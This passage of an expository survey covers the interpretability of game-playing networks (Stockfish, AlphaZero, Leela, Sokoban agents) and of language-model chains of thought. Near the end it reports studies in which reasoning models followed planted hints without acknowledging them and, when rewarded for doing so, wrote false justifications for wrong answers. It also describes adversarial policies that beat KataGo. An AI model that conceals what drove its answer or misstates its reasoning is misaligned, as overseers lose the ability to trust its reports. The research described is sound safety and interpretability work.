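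AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, or about 875 times as many. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective approach "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search", but its search is still far larger than a human's. At Michie and Johnston's rate of 18 discriminations a second, a person reading without a break would need about three days to read one minute of AlphaZero's search and more than seven years to read one minute of Stockfish's.

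A reader would learn more about each position from the seven-year version, because they could break any of Stockfish's scores into named terms. AlphaZero therefore reduced the obstacle of size but added a separate one, representation.

The two programs also differ in how they combine scores, as Stockfish uses minimax and AlphaZero averages. Silver and colleagues expected a network to make occasional large errors. Minimax can carry the largest of these to the top of the tree, whereas averaging over many positions tends to cancel them out. Averaging may help AlphaZero play well, but it also means that, as in plain MCTS, no single end state accounts for a move's value.

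### Stockfish gives up its readable evaluation

Stockfish's developers then kept alpha-beta search but replaced the evaluation function with NNUE, a neural network small enough to score every position in the search on an ordinary processor. The Chess Programming Wiki (2023) credits Hisayori Noda, a programmer from the shogi community, with introducing NNUE to Stockfish in 2019.

For a while Stockfish used both evaluations. After a change in August 2020, it applied the network to positions where material was fairly even and the hand-written function to the rest, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*. By then the network had raised Stockfish's playing strength by around 100 Elo points. A player with a 100-point advantage can expect to score about 64 per cent. The developers deleted the hand-written function in 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 uses a "fully neural network-based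 approach", according to its release notes.

| | Stockfish 8 | AlphaZero | Stockfish since 16.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | alpha-beta | MCTS guided by a network | alpha-beta |
| Evaluation | hand-written features | large neural network | small neural networks |
| Positions per second | about 70 million | about 80,000 | millions |
| Can a reader split a score into named terms? | Yes | No | No |
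| Does a move's value come from one end state? | Yes | No | Yes |

As with Deep Blue, a person can still examine a decision by the new Stockfish by playing a rejected move and following the replies, but the program no longer lists the features behind each score. This loss matters most in quiet positions, where a person can't point to a captured piece to explain why one line scores higher than another. The unit of the score has also changed. Since version 15.1, +1 has stood for a particular probability of winning instead of the value of a pawn.

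Players disagreed about how much this mattered. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, the user amchess called the deletion a very bad idea, because the old terms corresponded to those in strategy books and comparing the two evaluations showed where human understanding ended and "the 'inhuman' takes over". Another user was surprised that anyone had ever considered the hand-written functions human-like. The second user had a point, because although the features had human names, the developers had set many of the weights by automatic tuning, so the weights did not necessarily reflect a grandmaster's judgment.

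The loss has also affected researchers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, took its list of human chess concepts from Stockfish 8, which was then nine years old, because no newer readable evaluation exists.

The two designs have moved closer together. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, can train its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new kind of network raised Leela's strength by over 100 Elo points, and that some versions beat Stockfish in elite tournaments. The paper also describes modern engines' behaviour as "opaque even to experts".

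### Reading human concepts from a network

Nobody wrote AlphaZero's evaluation, so researchers have had to look for familiar ideas inside it. The network processes a position in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) mainly uses *concept probing*, which tests whether a simple formula can recover a human concept from the activations. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was one of the researchers.

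Probing one layer for one concept works like this:

1. Pick a concept that a program can calculate for any position, such as whether a player still has both bishops.
2. Run the network on a large set of positions, and record the layer's 16,384 activations for each. McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 positions from human games.
3. Find weights that make a weighted sum of the activations match the concept as closely as possible. A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero.
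4. Test the result on new positions.

The predictor has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the concept directly from the locations of the pieces, and its accuracy would then show nothing about what the network had computed. McGrath and colleagues also ran two controls, one that probed the network's input instead of a layer and one that replaced the concept with random numbers.

For concepts with a range of values, they measured success by

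$$r^2=1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the probe}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}.$$

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 4 and the probe gives 1, $r^2$ is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the mean scores 0.

Many of the concepts were terms in Stockfish 8's evaluation function, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. They probed for each concept in every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. A second network, trained from scratch, gave similar results.

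Many of the probes worked even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. From the tenth layer on, the probe for Stockfish 8's total score had an $r^2$ above 0.75 after 64,000 of the million training steps. Many concepts started to become readable at about 32,000 steps, around when AlphaZero's choice of openings also changed rapidly. The researchers also used human concepts to predict the network's value for a position. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later, which is roughly the order in which people learn chess.

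Probes for threats and for the balance of material were most accurate in the early layers and then got much worse. The network may use this information and discard it, or it may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Several pawn concepts were hard to detect in any layer. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate improved from layer to layer, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead even without the search.

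McGrath and colleagues also examined the probe's worst mistakes in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 extreme cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such captures because its search always plays them out before scoring. AlphaZero has no such rule, so its network has to account for them, and the probe's errors reflected this difference between the two programs.

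### What a probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. The probe may even have found something that only correlates with the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that no particular value of $r^2$ establishes that a concept is present. An $r^2$ of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8, so some of what made it stronger could lie in that quarter.

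To find out whether a network uses a particular concept or component, researchers have to alter it and observe how the network's behavior changes. Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero by shifting a layer's activations in the direction of a known strategic concept. The network then solved more puzzles that required the concept, and the effect was larger for concepts the researchers had located more accurately. Researchers can also switch off parts of a network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that doing this to Maia-3, a network with 5 million parameters, revealed a component that suppresses aimless knight moves.

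A network that encodes human concepts in ordinary positions may also still play poorly in unusual positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its rating of 2,750 fell to nearly amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares but keeps almost all the rules.

More fundamentally, researchers have to name a concept before they can probe for it, so probing can't reveal ideas that people don't already have.

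### Finding concepts in rejected lines

Schut and colleagues tried to get around this problem by using the search tree. AlphaZero's search selects some lines of play over others, and they assumed that a concept explained each choice. For example, if the chosen line leads to more active pieces than the rejected one, then a signal in the network that tracks piece activity should be higher throughout the chosen line than in the rejected one.

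They therefore looked for a direction in the network's activations that separates the two lines. If $z_t^+$ stands for a layer's activations at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ for those at the same step of the rejected line, they wanted a list of weights $v$ with

$$v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\qquad\text{for every step } t,$$

and among all such lists they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size. For a plan that keeps something bad from happening, the inequality points the other way. A rejected line counted only if the search had clearly preferred the other, by a difference in value of at least 0.2, by visit counts, or both.

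With 16,384 activations and only a few inequalities, many directions will fit, and most of them may mean nothing. The researchers added rejected lines that branch off at later moves, which rules out some of these. They acknowledge that many of the remaining candidates were already known to people or applied to only one position, so they filtered them in three ways:

- **Difficulty.** They used only positions where the final AlphaZero disagreed with a version 75 Elo points weaker, since the right move there must have come late in training.
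- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which seldom found the right moves, on examples of the concept. It had to improve more than it did after training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

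The novelty test measures how the network represents human games, not what people know. A grandmaster could understand an idea that rarely appears in the sample of games.

### Four grandmasters

To teach the surviving concepts, which had no names, Schut and colleagues made puzzles from positions where each concept was strongly present. They gave the puzzles to four leading grandmasters: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The players spent two hours solving the puzzles, an hour studying AlphaZero's main lines for the same positions, and then two hours on new puzzles about the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments didn't give a wrong reason for it.

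The paper gives percentages without saying which player is which. With 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, they correspond to these numbers:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from g5. If Black drives it away with a pawn, the bishop goes to e3, but the pawn's advance has weakened the position of Black's king. In one line, White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead, which works only because the pawn has moved. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and correctly explained its purpose. This player solved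 none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four afterwards.

Every player improved, but the evidence is weak. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. The before and after puzzles were different, so the second set may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues describe no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. They did make a similar comparison for the student networks, and training on random positions also led to some improvement. Without a control group for the grandmasters, it is hard to tell whether they learned the specific concepts or just got better at guessing what AlphaZero would do.

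Matching AlphaZero's moves doesn't always mean playing well. In one puzzle, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent, so it doesn't reward choosing one drawing move over another.

The study suggests that experts can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas in an afternoon. How many of its ideas they could learn that quickly is unknown, because the filters deliberately selected concepts that a learner could acquire from examples. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest human level". It may not work for other players, since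 those in the study were among the best in the world.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model could teach such a concept in conversation, by giving examples and setting quizzes. The test would be whether the student can tell which new positions contain the concept. This measures understanding better than the ratings in most studies of explained search, but the paper doesn't report trying it with chess players.

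*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) asked eight language models to explain why an engine prefers one move to another. The models often relied on superficial observations about the position instead of ideas that carry over to other positions. The paper also presents a method that discovers reusable concepts and uses them to write explanations. The paper scores an explanation by how well its ideas separate good positions from bad ones, and states that this score doesn't measure whether the ideas match the engine's internal reasoning. A player could learn from such an explanation even if it didn't match that reasoning.

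### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

These methods all start from what a program does well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead looked for what a strong program does badly. They studied KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. They trained other programs solely to beat it, and these won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human.

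The attacking programs won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same approach worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the fault was probably not specific to one network. Human experts could also learn the method and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without computer help during the game.

Ordinary inspection had not revealed the weakness, though anyone could download KataGo, read its code, and see its top-ranked moves and estimated chances of winning in any position. Players used this information every day to study their own games. But these were normal games, in which KataGo's estimates are very reliable, so players had little reason to look for positions where it was wrong.

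The weakness was therefore understandable, though hard to find. People could use the method once they had seen it, so a lack of human concepts can't have been the main obstacle. Before that, they had no reason to look at the right positions, and Go has far too many positions to check them all.

Understanding the weakness was also not enough to remove it. Wang and colleagues report that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. The horizon effect in chess programs came from a rule people had written, but KataGo's developers had no such rule to rewrite and could only give the network more examples and test it again.

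## Chess and Sokoban networks that look ahead without a search program

In AlphaZero and Stockfish, a neural network scores positions and a separate program searches through them. Someone who can't read the network can still read the search. If engineers remove the search program, the network computes a move by passing the position through its layers, and there is no search record to read. Some networks play very well this way, and researchers have asked whether they carry out something like a search in their activations.

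An observer can't tell from the moves alone whether a network looks ahead. Suppose a network gives up a knight and then delivers checkmate with a rook. It may have calculated the checkmate in advance, or it may have learned in training that knight sacrifices near a trapped king tend to win, and it would play the same move in either case.

### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how strong such a network can become. They took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each for 50 milliseconds, which would take a single computer about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's 15.3 billion estimates. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, predicts the chance of winning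 after each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction, without generating any of the opponent's replies.

In fast games on the website Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that the network's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. They also compared the network with other systems on 10,000 chess puzzles and in a tournament.

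| System | Search program? | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| AlphaZero, 400 iterations per move | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 iterations per move | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

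The transformer did get a little help from search in games it was already winning. Many moves in those games scored close to 100 per cent, and it switched between them without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the researchers had Stockfish choose among them.

Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network can't have memorised the answers. It could still have memorised patterns that recur in new positions. This possibility should be taken seriously because the grandmaster-level network in the previous section dropped to nearly amateur level when the pieces started on shuffled squares.

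Depth might be evidence of looking ahead, because a network that calculates move by move would need enough layers to carry out the steps. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters. The 16-layer network solved 81 per cent of the puzzles and the two-layer network solved 55 per cent, but the four-layer network solved only 41 per cent. A network could also use extra layers to recognise more complicated patterns.

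### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers have to examine the activations to find out whether a network looks ahead. If it does, it should represent later moves somewhere in them, and altering that information should change the move it plays now. A network that recognises sacrifices by the pattern of pieces does not need to represent the rook move that follows.

| Method | What the researcher does | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
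|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predicts a later move from the activations with a simple formula | The information is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Intervention | Changes the activations and observes the output | The network uses the information | How the network produced it |
| Circuit account | Traces how the weights create and change the information | How the network processes it | Whether the process decides the output in other positions |

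### A later move inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used the first two methods on Leela Chess Zero's move-choosing network, without its search program. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

In one position that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. They wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook move when choosing the knight move.

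The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a much smaller network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also removed puzzles that Leela got wrong, because they would not have known which line of play to look for. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent of the original set.

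Their main method was *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For the knight sacrifice, it works like this:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that spoils the correct move. Run the network on this version and save its activations.
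3. Run the network on the original position again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

A large fall means that the replaced activations held information the network needed. The change in step 2 has to be subtle, so a program tried many small changes and kept one that ruined the move for Leela but hardly affected the smaller network. This was meant to isolate what Leela computes that the smaller network doesn't.

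Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

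The important square also changed from layer to layer. In the knight example, it was the altered square in the early layers, the rook's landing square in the middle layers, and the knight's landing square in the late layers. So information about the third move seems to travel to the first move's landing square.

Leela is a transformer, and it moves information between squares with components called attention heads. For a given chess position, each of its 360 heads has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from another. In a head called L12H12, Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095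 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. When they blocked the information leaving that square in the heads for the piece that makes the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles used for this test. Blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

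Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the first. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

The probe and the interventions support each other, but the evidence is incomplete. The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, although any calculation of the line has to include it. The results were also weaker when the reply landed on a different square from the first move. The two moves landed on the same square in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece, but in only 47 per cent of the original collection. Some of the components may therefore specialise in sacrifices.

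### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move mattered in most types of puzzle. A probe could still detect the seventh, but with low accuracy, and Cruz considers this close to the network's limit.

He also tested whether the network considers more than one line, a question Jenner and colleagues had left open. He selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which Leela assigned about equal probability. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if the network compares where the lines lead.

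Cruz's results also show that the mechanism depends on the type of position. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and checkmate follows, while another head is more active in long lines without checkmate. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at the start of a line or two moves later. This could reflect a general procedure that the network applies repeatedly, or a large pattern-matcher that happens to cover several moves. Cruz writes that he can't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

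### Correct moves that the network discards

A network that looks ahead may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies Leela's final step to the activations of earlier layers, which reveals the move the network would choose if the later layers did nothing. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranks the correct move first, but the full network plays something else. The paper calls these *forgotten puzzles* and collects 8,648 of them, almost half of which end in checkmate, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues.

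They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on these failures. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and the same weight in L12H12 mattered. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. The network had apparently computed the right line and then discarded it.

The discarded move was a sacrifice in 87 per cent of cases, and the replacement was usually a quiet move. The researchers suspected that training had made the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations of a late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

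That figure probably overstates how well the cause has been isolated. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore discarded answers. Puzzles reward aggressive play, and a more aggressive network will solve more of them for several reasons. With the shift, the network gained 519 puzzles but lost 129 that it had previously solved.

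The last layers still make the network stronger overall. In the researchers' tournament, the full network had a rating of 2268, while the version that stopped two layers earlier had 1356. Caution seems to work well in ordinary games but not in these positions. When the researchers restored the search program, it found the discarded moves again if it had enough time.

### Plans on a Sokoban grid

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding success, without giving it a model of the game to search. The network solved more puzzles when they made it wait a few steps before moving, possibly because it used the extra computation to plan.

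The network has three layers, which it runs three times for every step in the game, and each layer keeps 32 numbers in memory for each square. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this design and guessed that it might store, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for either.

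Their probes predicted both much better from the network's memory than from the board itself, using only the 32 numbers for that square. The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes abandons a route that a wall blocks. If the network has to wait for five steps, the arrows predict its later actions more accurately.

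To test whether the network follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory of squares on the short route, and added the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

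| Layer changed | Player's route: probe's pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe's pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns sometimes worked too, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network in any way. But they worked much less often, especially in the third layer. The levels were also simple. Bush and colleagues designed 25 of each type and produced the rest of the 200 by rotating and reflecting them.

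### Thinking time and pacing

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult standard levels instead. Their network has 1.29 million parameters. A probe predicted over 90 per cent of its box movements even 50 steps in advance.

Interventions were less successful here. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the push as intended in 49 per cent of cases on average. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5 per cent. Interventions on the player's own route succeeded in only 20.7 per cent of cases, far below the results on the simple levels. Their later work suggests this is because the player's planned route affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box.

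Six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. In the levels that the network could solve only with these extra steps, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step loses points. They suspected that this *pacing* gives the network time to finish its plan.

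Several tests support the idea that these circles give the player time to plan. The probe's predictions improved about 60 per cent faster per step during the circles than at comparable moments outside them. Making the player think for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the player followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60 per cent of levels. A person watching the game would see only a pointless walk, and would have to explain it as a mistake if they relied on the board alone.

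### How the network extends a plan

A probe has to combine many numbers to produce its arrows. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could often read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers examined every channel by hand and counted 59 that hold parts of the plan. In some of these, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right, while others represent other directions or the player's moves.

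Erasing what these 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of plan channels explains only part of the gap.

They then looked at the weights that update the channels. The network applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. Some kernels put a mark next to a box or a target, and others extend a line of marks by one square. In a simplified example, a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 6. An arrow means "push a box right from here".

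| Round | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | → | | | | → | |
| 2 | → | → | | → | → | |
| 3 | → | → | → | → | → | |

The two lines meet after three rounds, whereas a line from the box alone would need five. If a wall is in the way, the network puts negative numbers there, and the kernels spread these back along the line. This erases the line's last few steps and lets another route grow. Other kernels make a line turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. When two routes conflict, the one with the stronger marks suppresses the other.

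Researchers can use this account to decide what to change in the network. The network had trained only on 10×10 grids, and long routes faded before they were complete. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the network solved a 40×40 level. They also found similar kernels in four other networks they trained separately.

### Is it search?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a search as producing several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They could not find a number in it that represented a plan's value, and the thinking time a level needed did not match the number of positions that a standard search algorithm examined.

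Bush and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They describe what they found as a parallel search from both ends. The later account of the kernels fits between the two. Routes compete and blocked ones disappear, which resembles search. But the route with the strongest marks wins, and nobody has shown that a mark's strength measures how good the outcome would be.

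The evidence for search is weaker for Leela. Cruz's experiments with rival moves suggest that the network does some comparison between lines, but nobody has described the steps involved. Much of its strength probably comes from recognizing patterns. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that a newer Leela network finds the only drawing move in a *fortress*, a position where the stronger side can never break through, which looking seven moves ahead would not prove.

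The choice of positions is another reason for caution. Jenner and colleagues discarded 97.5 per cent of their puzzles, and puzzles are already unusual positions. They chose their filters before testing for look-ahead and claim only that it occurs in some positions, which their evidence supports. Nobody yet knows how often look-ahead decides a move in an ordinary game.

These networks may also be unrepresentative, because they are small and easy to inspect. The Sokoban network's memory has the same layout as the board, and Leela's activations are sorted by square, so the researchers knew where to look. Leela, though, was built to win games, not for research. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man. However, when Taufeeque and colleagues tested a network of a different design, only one of their main findings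 held.

### Symbols that nobody wrote

A channel that means "a box here will go right" is a discrete item with a clear meaning, much like a fact in a Mars rover's planning model. That meaning emerged in training without anyone specifying it, and researchers discovered it afterwards by testing. So a sub-symbolic network can contain parts that people can read almost like symbols. These parts were also fairly compact, because the network reuses the same kernels on every square. This agrees with Søgaard's view that the number of things to follow matters more than whether each one came with a definition.

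Interpreting these networks, however, depended on researchers guessing well what the networks might represent, as concept probing did in AlphaZero. Bush and colleagues had to guess that the network might store push directions before they could train a probe for them. Jenner and colleagues had to guess that Leela represents a later move on that move's destination square. Taufeeque and colleagues needed no probe for their channels, but they could still recognise only meanings they thought of, and 21 of the 96 channels have no label.

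Leela's network also produces no search tree to print, whereas Deep Blue's logs at least listed the line it expected. An inspector can play a rejected move on Leela's board and run the network again, but this produces a new calculation from a new position. In a forgotten puzzle, this test would probably make the network look better than it was, because once the correct first move has been played, the network gives every later winning move a probability above 50 per cent, even though it would not have played that first move itself.

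## Language models that reason in text

Researchers have to look for plans in the activations of the Sokoban and chess networks because these networks leave no written record of what they compute. Many language models, however, write out intermediate steps in ordinary sentences, called a *chain of thought*, before answering a question.

The process that generates a chain of thought is much harder to read than the chain itself. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network with billions of weights calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again. The symbolic steps in the chain therefore come from a sub-symbolic network and, usually, random choices. Readable symbols are not enough to make the system transparent,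 because someone can read the whole chain without learning why the model gave its answer.

### Chains, votes and trees

In the simplest arrangement, a model writes one chain of reasoning and then one answer. At first, people prompted models to write these chains by asking them to think step by step. Since 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to write them through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer is right.

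Because the sampling is random, a model can produce different chains of reasoning for the same question. A program can collect several chains and return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. It can also use a second model to score the chains, then return the answer from the highest-scoring one.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) describes a method that searches an explicit tree of partial solutions. The language model proposes and rates the next steps, and an ordinary search program selects which to keep. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, a good first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 solved 74 per cent of 100 hard puzzles with tree search and 4 per cent with a single chain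 of thought.

Someone who asks why the program dropped the step 4 + 9 = 13 might find that the model rated the remaining numbers, 10, 13 and 13, as hopeless. Anyone can check that rating in this puzzle, but on a harder task it would be a network's score with no explanation, like AlphaZero's value for a position. Reasoning models now often try an approach, abandon it and start another within a single chain of thought, without a separate search program.

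### A vote with conflicting arguments

Suppose a program asks a model five times whether 3,599 is a prime number, and gets these invented replies:

| Sample | Argument | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 514 = 3,599 | Not prime |
| 2 | No prime below 59 divides it, but 59 × 61 = 3,599 | Not prime |
| 3 | No prime up to 53 divides it, and that is far enough to check | Prime |
| 4 | 13 × 277 = 3,599 | Not prime |
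| 5 | None of 2, 3 and 5 divides it | Prime |

The majority answer, "not prime", is correct and has three votes to two. But samples 1 and 4 each contain a false multiplication (7 × 514 is 3,598, and 13 × 277 is 3,601), and sample 2 contradicts both. Sample 3 gives the minority answer, but its results match sample 2's for every prime up to 53, and its only error is stopping too early.

The number 3,599 isn't prime because it equals 59 × 61, but the program returned "not prime" because three chains ended with that answer. It would have returned the same result if sample 2 had contained nonsense followed by the same last line. The faithful explanation is therefore the count of final answers, much as it is a move's average in Monte Carlo tree search. A person who wants to know about 3,599 would learn more from sample 2, but reading it would make them too confident in the program's next answer.

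The count also depends on chance. If each chain independently has a 60 per cent chance of ending in "not prime", five chains will produce a majority for it about 68 per cent of the time, and 101 chains about 98 per cent. More samples make the answer more stable without making the arguments consistent. With a scorer instead of a vote, the answer comes from a single chain, but that chain is selected by a score from another neural network.

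### Hints that change the answer

With a single chain there is no vote to explain, but the chain may still leave out what decided the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on other models. It works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
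2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular option, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is right.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models learned to do so but mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. They often wrote false arguments for the wrong option instead, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

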